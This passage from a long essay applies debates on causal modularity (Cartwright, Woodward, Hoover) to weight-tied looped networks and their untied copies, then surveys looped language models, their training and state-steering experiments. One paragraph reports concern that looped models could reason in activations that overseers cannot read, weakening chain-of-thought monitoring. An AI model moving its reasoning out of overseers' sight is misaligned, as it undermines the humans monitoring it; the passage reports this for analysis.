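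The carburettor example may not be conclusive either. Cartwright writes each parameter as a function of the geometry and of other influences that she leaves unspecified. If one of these influences affected only β, an engineer could use it to change the law for airflow without changing the others. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that this is normal, because the complete cause of anything is so complicated that two effects rarely share all of it. Cartwright replies that his claim may be plausible for one-off events, but not for repeatable behaviour that depends on a single underlying structure.

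Digital loops give Hausman some support, because a memory error can corrupt a single reading of the weight. Cartwright replies that such disturbances tend to destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that can set the effect to any value in its range. A flipped digit can produce only a few wrong weights. An engineer can avoid that limitation by deliberately supplying a different number for one pass.

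### The loop under Woodward's definition

Woodward, in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, calls a system of equations modular if it meets two conditions:

1. Each equation continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side.
2. For each equation, it is possible to intervene on the variable on its left-hand side so as to disrupt that equation alone and leave the others unchanged.

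The loop passes if the variables are its states. When someone sets one state, the next equation still predicts the following state correctly, which meets the first condition. Only the equation that normally produces that state stops applying, which meets the second. The untied copy passes for the same reasons.

So a system can have one weight in all its laws and still be modular by Woodward's definition. The second condition only requires that someone can replace a law with a fixed value, as activation patching does. The carburettor argument is about a stronger requirement, that someone can keep the law but change its coefficient. The copy meets this requirement but the loop doesn't, because no change that lasts the whole run can turn the loop's 0.5 into 0.6 for pass two only.

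Cartwright's statement of modularity is closer to Woodward's than her argument suggests. In *Causation*, she says that modularity requires either that someone can vary one law without the rest or that the external variables can all vary independently. Her formula for varying a law replaces it with a constant. Someone could perhaps do that to the carburettor by using a pump to hold the chamber at a chosen air pressure without changing its geometry. The law for pressure would then no longer apply, while the law for airflow could stay the same. The shared geometry therefore rules out adjusting the laws one at a time, but not necessarily overriding them one at a time.

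Woodward sometimes asks for more than overriding. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), he holds that the parts of a mechanism must be independently changeable. His example is a block sliding down a slope. Greasing the slope changes the law of friction but not the law for the pull of gravity, and moving the whole apparatus to a weaker gravitational field does the reverse, so friction and gravity are separate components. If changing the law for one supposed part always changes the law for another, he takes this as a sign that we have divided the mechanism wrongly.

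By this test, the loop has one part that acts three times, while the copy has three parts that each act once. This is a real difference in causal organisation, and it comes from Woodward's own work. But it depends on treating a change of weight as lasting for the whole run, and Woodward's permissive standard of possibility also allows a weight that differs in only one pass.

Woodward discusses a similar case in the brain. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal grasps a peanut and when it sees another animal do so. If two functions used exactly the same structure in the same place at the same time, he asks why we shouldn't say that one mechanism performs both. That conclusion also seems right for a physical loop, but the argument for it is weaker because the passes happen in the same place at different times.

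### The missing variable

Hausman and Woodward's defence of modularity is part of their defence of the *causal Markov condition*. According to this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. For example, if air pressure is the only common cause of the barometer's reading and the storm, then once we know the pressure, the reading gives us no further information about the storm. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who holds this view is committed to the condition.

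The part of their case that applies to shared weights is simpler. As Woodward restates it, suppose that in a model X causes both Y and Z, and Y does not influence Z. If every way of fixing Y disrupts the law connecting X to Z, then fixing Y changes Z even when X stays the same. The model has no link from Y to Z, so it is wrong or incomplete.

Cartwright (2002) rejected this in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*. She argued that the equations list the causes of each effect and give the form of the law that connects them, and that what would happen if one of the laws no longer held is a separate question. Woodward replies that Cartwright hasn't explained what it means to list the true causes if the list has no implications for what would happen under manipulation.

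In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in their argument, and reconstructed it. They also questioned her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products by chance. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) called their proof invalid. She added that its premise is that any relation that passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects.

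The argument about incomplete models doesn't depend on that proof, and it suggests an obvious repair for the loop, which is to make the weight a variable, as in the richer model of the three-pass network. Raising the weight then replaces only the equation that sets its value, and the equations for the states are still true. We can repair the carburettor model in the same way by adding the chamber's geometry as a variable. A new design then changes the value of that variable but not the more general laws. In both cases, modularity seemed to fail because the model left out the shared feature.

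Cartwright would probably not accept the repair. In her toaster example, she considers and rejects counting the bolts as a further cause of the rack's movement. The bolts explain why the toaster obeys the laws it does, and she thinks we shouldn't confuse such facts with the causes that operate inside a working toaster. She says it is meaningless to ask whether levers move racks without a particular design in mind.

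Woodward replies that one can unbolt the rack and move it by hand. It doesn't matter whether what remains is still a toaster of that design. A lever bolted to a rack will also move the rack in any other machine, as long as both are rigid and free to move.

Both positions make sense for a network. While it runs, its weights are part of what makes it this network, and its activations change. During training the weights change constantly, and an engineer wants to know what effects those changes have. Cartwright ends her 2001 paper by accepting that one factor, working in one way in one place, can be a cause for some purposes and not for others. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the loop and its copy have the same causal structure.

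The disagreement also concerns method. Woodward compares modularity to our visual system's built-in assumption that light comes from above. It can mislead us, but it is reliable enough to be the default. He asks how anyone could learn how a machine works by taking it apart without some such default. In her reply, printed with Woodward's chapter, Cartwright says that modularity seems to her to have nothing to do with causality. For prediction we need to know that a claim will still be true in the new circumstances, and she doesn't see why one special kind of stability should define causation.

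Network research supports Woodward's view that taking things apart is valuable, since activation patching relies on later passes working normally after a researcher overrides an earlier one. Activation patching works equally well with tied and untied weights.

### Causes with no handle of their own

Cartwright also argues that an experimenter doesn't need a separate way to manipulate each cause. Researchers testing a drug rarely look for a way to give it without raising the patients' spirits. They usually give other patients a placebo and subtract its effect. So an intervention can affect the outcome by a second route, as long as the experimenter knows how large that effect is.

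Cartwright makes the argument for linear systems, where the effects of different routes add up. In the loop they don't add up exactly, because of the cross terms. If we raise the shared weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and subtract the separate effects of layers 1 and 3 from the total, 0.101 is left for pass two, but changing layer 2 alone raises the output by only 0.075. For a weight change of 0.01 instead of 0.1, subtraction gives 0.00775 and the correct figure is 0.0075, so her method works well for small changes.

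Cartwright has another objection to requiring that each causal link can be changed separately. She describes a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one link without disturbing them all. If modularity were universal, she says, either nobody could build such a device or nothing inside it would cause anything else. She calls the first option a strange limit on engineering, like claiming that nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused. Similarly, if a chip's weights were etched into a sealed casing, its early states would surely still cause its later ones. Woodward can agree, since he doesn't require anyone to be able to carry out the intervention. The objection is more damaging to accounts that define causes by what people can actually control.

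### Coupled equations are not shared weights

In *The Manipulability Account of Causation applied to Physical Systems*, Vervoort (2011) gives a different argument, based on physics. He claims that nearly every system studied in physics has *coupled* equations, meaning equations that share a variable. Changing one variable then changes the others, so he concludes that nobody can hold the rest fixed. If he is right, Woodward's notion of direct causation does not apply to such systems, and only total causes remain.

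The loop's equations are coupled, because h₂ appears in both the second and the third. Vervoort would treat them as relations that hold in both directions. If h₂ is 1.9, then h₁ must be 1.8 by the second equation, and h₀ must be 1.6 by the first. These values are correct if someone raised h₂ by changing the input. But if an experimenter overwrites h₂ in memory, h₁ stays at 1.5, because the network has already computed it. Vervoort allows that taking time into account could restore a direction to causation, and in a network the order of the passes provides that direction.

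Vervoort presents his argument as a development of Cartwright's, and equates the harnessing of her carburettor's laws with coupling. But equations are coupled when they share a variable, whereas the carburettor's laws are harnessed because the same physical feature influences their parameters. The untied copy's equations are coupled in exactly the same way as the loop's, but each has its own weight, which an engineer can change separately. In one of Vervoort's own examples, a voltage source drives current through three resistors in parallel, so its voltage appears in the equation for each current. Replacing one resistor still leaves the other two equations unchanged.

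### Reading causal order from parameters

Economists have long had to deal with parameters that appear in several equations, because one government policy can affect many decisions. Suppose a state taxes wealth at 10% a year. A fortune of 100 falls to 90 after one year and 81 after two:

W₁ = (1 − τ) × W₀ and W₂ = (1 − τ) × W₁, with τ = 0.1.

This is a two-pass loop with a weight of 0.9. Raising the tax to 20% leaves 80 after the first pass and 64 after the second. An economist who had estimated the second equation from past data and treated its 0.9 as fixed would predict 72 instead of 64. The economist Robert Lucas famously criticised forecasts that assume, as this one does, that relations observed under an old policy will hold under a new one.

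In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to find causal order in such models. If some of the equations can be solved without the rest, the variables they determine come first, and variables that depend on those values come later. Since one can rewrite the same equations in many ways, each with a different order, Simon chose between versions according to which parameters an experimenter, or nature, could change separately. Cartwright notes that his approach requires that each factor can vary by itself.

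The economist Kevin Hoover developed this into a comparison of parameters. X causes Y if every parameter that affects X also affects Y, and at least one other parameter affects Y but not X. In Cartwright's summary, anything we do to affect X will affect Y too, but not the reverse. The economist Stephen LeRoy makes a similar comparison with *external variables*, which nothing else in the model determines.

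Apply this to the tax. The first year's wealth depends on the starting fortune and the tax rate, and so does the second year's. Neither has anything of its own, so neither causes the other. If the law set a separate rate for each year, the second rate would affect only W₂, and W₁ would become a cause of W₂. The same thing happens in the networks:

| State | What it depends on in the loop | What it depends on in the copy |
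|---|---|---|
| h₁ | h₀, w | h₀, w₁ |
| h₂ | h₀, w | h₀, w₁, w₂ |
| h₃ | h₀, w | h₀, w₁, w₂, w₃ |

If only the input and the weights can be changed, and each weight keeps its value for the whole run, the copy's states form a causal chain and the loop's states have no causal order. On this reading of Simon and Hoover, tied and untied networks differ by definition. The difference follows from the list of parameters, so no experiment is needed to find it.

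That is hard to believe as a claim about causes. A burglar who takes 40 at the end of the first year reduces the second year's wealth from 81 to 45, whatever the law on rates is. Cartwright uses the same pattern against Hoover's account, which she says can never make x a cause of y, or y a cause of x, when a single factor underlies both. She also finds it odd that causation should depend on how the cause came about rather than on the relation between the cause and its effect. In the networks, whether h₁ causes h₂ would depend on where an engineer stored the numbers.

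Hoover's condition can also be met where there is no causation. Suppose Ann and Bob pay the same wealth tax on fixed starting fortunes, and Bob may receive a bonus afterwards. The tax rate affects both people's wealth, and the bonus affects only Bob's. By Hoover's condition, Ann's wealth causes Bob's, although giving Ann money would not change Bob's wealth. Cartwright gives the general form of this example and suggests that it could arise in a machine like the toaster.

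A defender could respond that the list of external variables was too short. A burglary during the second year affects W₂ but not W₁, so adding burglaries to the list restores the order. In the loop, intervening on the states also restores the order. So does changing the stored weight between passes, since a change just before pass three affects h₃ but neither earlier state. The difference between tied and untied networks then disappears again.

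According to Cartwright, LeRoy and Pearl also both require a causal law to state unambiguously what a given change in the cause will do to the effect. In the copy, we can raise h₂ from 1.75 to 1.9 by raising the input to 1.6, the first weight to 0.8 or the second weight to 0.6, and the output is 1.95 each time. In the loop, changing the input also gives 1.95, but raising the shared weight to about 0.572 gives 2.09, because the new weight also applies in pass three. Raising h₂ to 1.9 therefore has one effect on the output in the copy but at least two possible effects in the loop, depending on how we raise it. A Pearl-style intervention on h₂ removes the ambiguity and gives 1.95 in both.

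### What equal parameters reveal

Knowing that two parameters are equal can also help someone who only observes a system. In some linear causal models, the data don't determine the strength of every effect. *Exploiting equality constraints in causal inference* (Zhang, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work out some of these effects by using outside knowledge that one parameter equals another or is a known multiple of it.

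In their numerical example, a and b both affect c, and hidden factors connect a with b and b with c. The correlation is 0.4 between a and b, 0.5 between a and c, and 0.82 between b and c. These correlations fit effects on c of 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b, but they fit effects of 0.4 and 0.25 equally well if the hidden factor behind b and c is stronger. Suppose we also know that b's effect is five-thirds of a's. The correlation between a and c equals a's effect plus 0.4 times b's effect, so a's effect must be 0.3 and b's 0.5.

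A common method in economics relies on the assumption that two effects are equal. To find out whether a higher minimum wage affects employment, researchers compared New Jersey, which raised its minimum, with Pennsylvania, which didn't. Hidden differences between the states could have distorted the result, but if those differences affect employment equally before and after the rise, researchers can measure the distortion from the earlier figures and subtract it. Zhang and colleagues give another example from households, where one person's treatment may affect someone else's health. Two sources of random variation provide only two equations for three unknown effects, but assuming that two of the effects are equal provides a third equation. If exact equality is too much to assume, approximate equality can still put limits on the answer.

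The three-pass network shows how much a constraint of this kind can help, although it isn't one of their linear problems because its unknown weights multiply each other. Suppose we know only that the input is 1 and the output is 1.875. Many combinations fit, such as weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.7, but if the three weights must be equal, each has to be 0.5.

Before any change, this inference works for both the loop and the copy because it uses the weights' values, not how they are stored. If someone raises the loop's weight to 0.6, an observer who assumes equality sees an output of 2.176 and correctly infers 0.6. If someone raises only layer 2 of the copy to 0.6, the output is 1.95 and the same observer infers about 0.527 for every layer, which is wrong for all three. The equality assumption holds under every weight intervention on the loop, but the copy's weights only started out equal and can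 be changed separately.

### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Weight-tied loop | Untied copy | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward's modularity, applied to states | Modular | Modular | Setting a state overrides one equation |
| The demand behind Cartwright's carburettor | Not modular | Modular | One weight gives all the loop's laws their coefficient |
| Woodward's test for parts of a mechanism | One part, used three times | Three parts | Separate parts must be separately changeable |
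| Vervoort's coupling | Not modular | Not modular | Neighbouring equations share a state |
| Simon and Hoover, with only the input and lasting weights external | No order among the states | A chain of causes | Only the copy's later states have parameters of their own |

The carburettor argument and the economists' criterion both separate the two networks, but they test for different things, and their results differ if the loop has iteration embeddings. In the three-pass network, these embeddings let the added 1 differ from pass to pass. Raising it to 1.15 in pass two alone leaves h₁ at 1.5 and changes h₂ to 1.9 and h₃ to 1.95. Each state now has its own parameter, so by Hoover's condition the loop's states form the same causal chain as the copy's. But the shared 0.5 still can't change in one pass only, so the loop still fails the stronger requirement that Cartwright's carburettor fails.

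It would be strange if adding a few numbers, which might all equal 1 and leave every output unchanged, could turn a sequence of unrelated states into a chain of causes. The economists' criterion is better understood as a guide to what a policymaker with certain powers can control separately. The carburettor argument gives a more stable reason to distinguish the networks. It identifies a difference in how their laws can change, though both networks obey the same laws until somebody changes a weight.

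## Looped and depth-grown language models: changing the weights in practice

Training repeatedly changes a network's weights, so every trained language model results from a long series of weight interventions. Tied and untied networks respond differently to these interventions, and researchers have measured the difference in models large enough to be useful. Researchers have also altered the states of trained looped models, but an untied copy would respond to those changes in exactly the same way.

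### Looped models in use

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Nanbeige 4.2-3B, a small model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, sends each token through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again. The company's technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), describes two passes as the best compromise, because further passes improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable. The engineers also tried adding the loop to an ordinary model that was already trained, but training with the loop from the start worked much better.

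Other models loop only their middle layers and run the first and last ones once. Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, gives the layer counts.

| Model | Layers run once at the start | Looped layers × passes | Layers run once at the end | Distinct layers | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2-3B | 0 | 22 × 2 | 0 | 22 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0 | 48 × 4 | 0 | 48 | 192 |
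| Dory1.0 4B | 8 | 20 × 2 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 | 12 × 3 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 26 | 28 × 2 | 24 | 78 | 106 |

An untied copy of Ouro would store four times as many layers as Ouro does, but an untied copy of GLM-5.4 would store only about a third more, because most of GLM-5.4's layers run only once.

A model that reuses its weights on every pass may still store each pass's intermediate results separately. A transformer stores some of these results for each token so that later tokens can use them. Ouro's released code keeps a separate store for every layer on every pass, 192 in all. Each layer therefore has one set of weights but four sets of stored results, which puts Ouro at least partly with the feedforward stacks whose layers all use the same weights. Nanbeige's engineers tested a version in which the two passes shared their stored results. That version needed half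 the memory for stored results but performed less well, so the released model keeps them separate.

Looping attracted wider attention shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model. *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published in The Information, reported that a technique behind Astra would make it reveal less of its "thinking". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping for part of the model. Companies monitor AI agents partly by reading their written reasoning, but a looped model can do more of its reasoning in activations, which nobody can read as text. Several experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

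Raschka doubts that looping explains much about Astra and calls it "just a tiny architectural tweak". Ordinary layers also compute in unreadable activations before each token appears, and a larger model without a loop might also need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of sequential steps, and a loop has the same depth as its untied copy. The worry about hidden reasoning concerns how much the model computes in its activations, regardless of how many sets of weights it stores, so it applies equally to both.

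### How one update reaches every pass

Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. By the sum rule from the three-pass network, a shared weight's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all its passes.

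In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the output. They extended it to recurrent networks by treating each time step as a layer. To keep the layers equivalent to the loop, they pooled the gradients of corresponding weights and changed all of those weights by the same amount. Current software usually stores each shared weight once and adds up the gradient contributions from each pass.

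The three-pass network shows what one training step does. With every weight at 0.5, the output is 1.875, and a small increase in the first, second or third weight raises the output by 0.25, 0.75 or 1.75 times that increase, respectively. Suppose the correct output is higher than 1.875, and the training rule raises each weight by 0.01 times that multiple.

In the untied copy, the weights become 0.5025, 0.5075 and 0.5175, and the output rises by 0.037. In the loop, the three effects add up to 2.75, so the single weight becomes 0.5275 and the output rises by 0.078. Although the two networks started with the same weights and learned from the same example by the same rule, they give different outputs after one step. The untied network also no longer copies the loop, because its three weights are no longer equal.

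The loop's output moved about twice as far as the copy's because the effects of its passes all had the same sign. If a two-pass loop instead has effects of +1 and −1, they cancel and its weight doesn't move, while one of the copy's weights can rise and the other fall, improving its output.

Li and colleagues worked out what this means for deep looped transformers. Their networks apply K layers R times, for a total of N = KR layer applications. Each layer has two *sublayers*: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The network therefore makes 2N sublayer applications.

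A sublayer adds its result to the incoming state. *DeepNorm*, an earlier recipe for very deep transformers, first multiplies the incoming state by α, then adds the sublayer's result and rescales the total to a standard size. It also multiplies some of the sublayer's starting weights by β. Raising α or lowering β weakens the sublayer's influence on the state, so the ratio β/α controls how far the output moves when the sublayer's weights change.

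The same ratio also limits the size of the update itself, since the gradient comes back along the same route. Each sublayer application therefore contributes a movement of at most about (β/α)², leaving aside constants such as the size of the training step. In an untied network, there are 2N such contributions:

2N(β/α)².

DeepNorm sets α = (2N)^¼ and β = (8N)^−¼, so β/α is 1/(2√N) and the total is ½ at any network depth.

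In a loop, all R passes contribute to one update and all of them then use it, so if they point the same way the total is R times as large:

2NR(β/α)².

With DeepNorm's settings this equals R/2, so it grows with every pass. The total is 4 for a loop with eight passes and ½ for an untied network of the same depth.

Li and colleagues' remedy, *DeepLoop*, changes the exponent from ¼ to ½, so that α = (2N)^½ and β = (8N)^−½. The ratio β/α becomes 1/(4N), and the total for a fully aligned loop becomes 1/(8K), which depends on the number of distinct layers but no longer on the number of passes.

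The exponent, p, has to double in a loop because aligned contributions make the total grow faster with N. The quantity (β/α)² shrinks in proportion to N^−4p. In an untied network, the number of contributions is proportional to N, so p = ¼ is just enough to keep their total from growing. In a loop with a fixed number of distinct layers, R grows in proportion to N, so the aligned total includes a factor proportional to N² and p must be at least ½. If alignment is partial and the extra factor grows as R^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, p must be at least (1 + γ)/4.

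Li and colleagues tested the rule on language models about the size of GPT-2 small and medium. It made almost no difference to models that ran their layers once, but it lowered the loss at every larger number of passes. When they varied p in a separate test with three passes, training became stable at around ½. Their argument concerns the worst case, and they don't claim that the passes of real models are perfectly aligned. The rule would also make updates too small in an untied network, where the total becomes 1/(8N) and each update has less effect as the network gets deeper. A loop and its untied copy can therefore start training with identical outputs but need different settings to learn well.

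### Copies that drift apart

Some engineers build deep models by *depth growing*. They train a shallow model, duplicate some of its middle layers, train the larger model for a while, and repeat until it is deep enough. Just after duplication, the original layers and their duplicates form an untied copy of a loop that runs those layers twice. The next training step gives each layer its own gradient, so the weights of the originals and their duplicates can then diverge.

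Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared looped, depth-grown and ordinary models. They grew models by two methods. MIDAS duplicates the middle block of layers, and LIDAS duplicates the layers at the exact middle of the stack. Growing a model took about 80% of the computation needed to train an ordinary one, because the model had fewer layers in the early stages of training.

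Their larger models had up to 24 distinct layers and 1.7 billion weights, and were trained on about 400 billion tokens. The table shows loss on text the models hadn't seen, where lower is better. The other columns are scores out of 100. Closed-book questions test what a model has memorised, and reasoning primitives include short puzzles such as following a chain of assignments to find a variable's value.

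| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Loss | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.60 | 13.61 | 34.62 |
| Depth-grown (MIDAS) | 24 | 24 | 1.97 | 18.43 | 15.91 | 40.88 |
| Depth-grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 19.07 | 18.18 | 48.02 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.30 | 5.42 | 35.42 |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.31 | 3.32 | 41.22 |
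| Middle 4 layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.00 | 6.91 | 39.88 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.41 | 2.19 | 16.58 |
| All 4 layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.10 | 3.35 | 33.84 |

Looping helped the four-layer model on every measure. In the 12-layer model, running every layer twice doubled the computation and made the loss worse, but raised the score on reasoning primitives from 35 to 41, well above the ordinary 24-layer model's. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar pattern in models based on a 24-layer design with a billion weights. The looped versions were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but better at reasoning primitives despite storing fewer layers.

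LIDAS had the gain in reasoning without the loss of knowledge. The table fits the idea that layers work better if they start out equal but can then diverge. It doesn't establish this, because the grown model also had twice as many distinct layers as the 12-layer loops and was trained on a different schedule. A cleaner test would take one looped model partway through training, untie the weights in a copy, and train both on the same text.

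The grown models kept some of the loop's organisation after their weights had separated. In both the looped models and the LIDAS model, attention's contribution to the state rose and fell every four layers, the size of the looped or duplicated block. Both kinds of model also relied more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block of a grown model that had never been trained as a loop, accuracy on some reasoning primitives rose by as much as a factor of two. Two networks can therefore have similar states while their weights respond differently to training.

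### The cost of sharing

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much a model loses when its layers share weights. In the main experiments, every model ran 20 layers per forward pass, counting repeats. The first two and last two layers ran once each, and the middle 16 runs used either 16 distinct layers once each, eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. Models of the same width therefore needed almost the same computation per token, but the more heavily looped ones had fewer weights.

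To compare them, Schwethelm and colleagues defined an effective number of weights:

N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

N_once is the number of weights used once, N_rec is the number of looped weights, and r is the number of passes. φ is 1 if running a layer r times is as good as having r distinct layers, and 0 if the repetitions add nothing. Across 116 training runs, the best estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, each looped weight is worth about 1.9 ordinary weights with four passes and about 2.6 with eight. A model with 410 million weights and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

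With equal training budgets, the looped models' loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary models' at four passes and 0.09 to 0.12 higher at eight. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained one pair of models with about 20 times their previous largest budget, the four-pass model's loss was still 0.061 higher.

An untied copy of the looped model would have exactly the same loss, so running the computation as a loop does not itself raise the loss. The ordinary model does better because training could change each of its layers separately. An exponent below 1 therefore measures the benefit of that capacity for change, which would be relevant to theories that tie consciousness to learning.

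Two variations in the training method changed the exponent φ. To save memory, engineers often compute gradients only for the last few passes of a loop, which is called *truncated backpropagation*. The update then reflects only those passes, but every pass uses the new weights. Truncation improved the loss but lowered φ to 0.38. Schwethelm and colleagues take the lower φ as a sign that truncation trains the loop poorly. In an untied stack, truncation would be much worse, because the early layers would receive no update.

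The other variation, *hyperconnections*, gives the state several parallel streams between passes and raised φ to 0.65. Giving the loop more room for its state thus recovered some of what it had lost by sharing weights.

### One weight, several functions

A loop applies the same weights on every pass, but the effect of a weight depends on the state it multiplies. For example, a unit might double its input, subtract 3, and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. When the input is 1, the result is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Raising the weight from 2 to 2.5 makes the result −0.5, so the output is still 0. When the input is 3, the same change raises the output from 3 to 4.5. If the input is 1 on one pass and 3 on the next, the change applies to both passes but has an immediate effect only on the second.

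Attention gives a transformer a more flexible version of this. For each token, an attention layer computes a *value*, which is the information other tokens can take from it, and an *attention pattern*, which is a list of proportions that determines how much information to take from each earlier token. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions. The weights that produce the patterns and values stay the same on every pass, but the state changes, so the same layer can take information from one token on the first pass and from another on the second.

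In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped transformers on a puzzle in which each node in a graph has an arrow to one other node. Given a starting node, the model has to find the node eight arrows further on. One version passed through a two-layer block eight times and another six times. During training, the researchers scored only the final answer.

Wu and colleagues decoded an answer from the state after every pass. In the eight-pass model, some walks advanced mainly one node per pass and others mainly two. In the six-pass model, which had to follow eight arrows, the speed was irregular. In both models the walk eventually reached the right node and stayed there, even when the loop ran longer. So the shared weights could advance the walk by one node, by two or not at all, depending on the state.

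### Changing the state between passes

To test whether the state controls the next step, Wu and colleagues froze all the weights of a six-pass model and ran it for one extra pass. Just before that pass, a small linear map adjusted each token's state. The map worked on one token at a time, so the frozen layers still had to combine information from several tokens to follow an arrow.

The extra pass moved one arrow beyond the answer in 48.2% of cases without a map, and in 99.6% with a map trained to produce that move. A second map, trained to produce a two-arrow move from the same state, succeeded in 98.2% of cases. Applying the one-arrow map before each of two successive passes gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but applying it before a third pass as well lowered accuracy to 56.3%. Mixing the two maps over eight passes lowered it to 10.1%.

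Much of this effect came from the attention patterns. Wu and colleagues ran the extra pass once with each map and copied only the second layer's attention patterns from one run into the other. Copying the patterns from the two-arrow run into the one-arrow run raised the share of two-arrow answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying them the other way raised the share of one-arrow answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Each run kept its own values, so the patterns alone were often, but not always, enough to switch the next step.

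They found the same mechanism in Ouro, using a language task in which people pass a letter from one to another and the model has to work out who ends up with it. After extra training on short chains, Ouro solved none of the 256 problems with eight transfers. With a map applied between passes, it solved 251. Copying the attention patterns from these steered runs into unsteered ones, at 16 selected places on the last pass, was enough for it to solve 248.

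An untied copy would produce the same results in all these experiments, because the maps and the copied patterns change activations, not the network's stored weights. If an experiment adds a pass, the copy needs extra layers with the same weights.

The maps contain weights, which slightly complicates the classification. In Ouro, one stored map acts before passes two, three and four. Applying it is a state intervention on the original model, but the combined system has new shared weights, and retraining the map changes the intervention before all three passes. An engineer could retrain the maps separately if each pass had its own.

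### Changing the shared block through training

Wu and colleagues also changed the weights by training five pairs of eight-pass models. The models in each pair started with the same weights and saw the same problems. For one model, training checked only the answer after pass eight. For the other, training also checked after each earlier pass whether the model had moved exactly one arrow.

They then ran all the models for a ninth pass. The models trained on final answers stayed where they were, and those trained step by step moved on by one arrow. Maps trained for each model confirmed that the training method had changed what the weights could do. A one-arrow map worked in 100% of cases for the step-by-step models and 66.5% for the others. For a two-arrow map, the figures were 13.2% and 50.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a map selects among computations the network has already learned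 and doesn't add new ones.

Here an untied copy would respond differently. An error after pass three depends only on the weights as used in the first three passes. In an untied network with a separate block for each pass, correcting that error would change only the first three of its eight blocks. In the loop, the correction changes the one block that every pass uses, so it also affects pass eight, and even a ninth pass that never took place during training. An engineer who added a ninth block to the untied network would have to choose its weights.

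### Layers that settle down

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, suggest by contrast that the passes of looped models become more and more alike. They tracked the states of four language models over up to 128 passes. In three of the models, each layer's output soon almost stopped changing from one pass to the next. Different layers settled on different states, so the loop as a whole repeated a fixed cycle. In the fourth model, Ouro, the states continued to drift.

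Within each pass, the layers often went through the same stages as an ordinary model does over its whole depth. In an ordinary model, early layers typically spread information between tokens and late ones refine the prediction. Each pass in Ouro turns the state into something close to a prediction, so on every pass after the first, the early layers also have to convert it back before the later layers refine it again.

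These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. Blayney and colleagues' main measure of attention is how widely it spreads over the tokens, not which tokens it favours, so a layer can follow a different arrow on each pass and still get the same score. A walk that stops at its destination has also settled, so the two studies partly describe different stages of the same process.

Blayney and colleagues also came close to changing one weight at every pass. They trained a series of small looped models in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state carries over directly into the next pass. In the three-pass network, ρ corresponds to the weight of 0.5. If that network ran forever, its state would settle at 2, but with a weight of 1 the state would grow by 1 on every pass.

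The language models behaved similarly. During training they ran for at most 16 passes. With ρ at 0.25, the layers went through the same stages on every later pass, up to the 128th. With ρ at 1, the states kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

Blayney and colleagues set the value of ρ before training, and the other weights then adapted to it. The choice of ρ could therefore also affect the output through those weights. Woodward's third condition rules out such a second route, so the experiment isn't a clean intervention on ρ. Changing ρ in a finished model would remove that route.

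We can calculate how such a change would affect the part of the state that carries over directly, ignoring everything else the layers compute. Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the state is disturbed by 1 unit before eight passes. Each pass leaves a quarter of the disturbance, so about 0.000015 remains at the end. Raising ρ to 1 in one pass of the untied copy leaves about 0.00006, still negligible. Raising the loop's shared ρ to 1 preserves the whole disturbance through any number of passes.

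## Four parity units and a feedforward chain: integrated information theory

The language-model experiments leave little doubt that tied and untied networks respond differently when their weights change. To judge whether a mind could depend on that difference, we need a theory of consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, is a good one to try first because it identifies consciousness with causal structure and has exact rules for calculating that structure from the results of interventions.

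### What the theory measures

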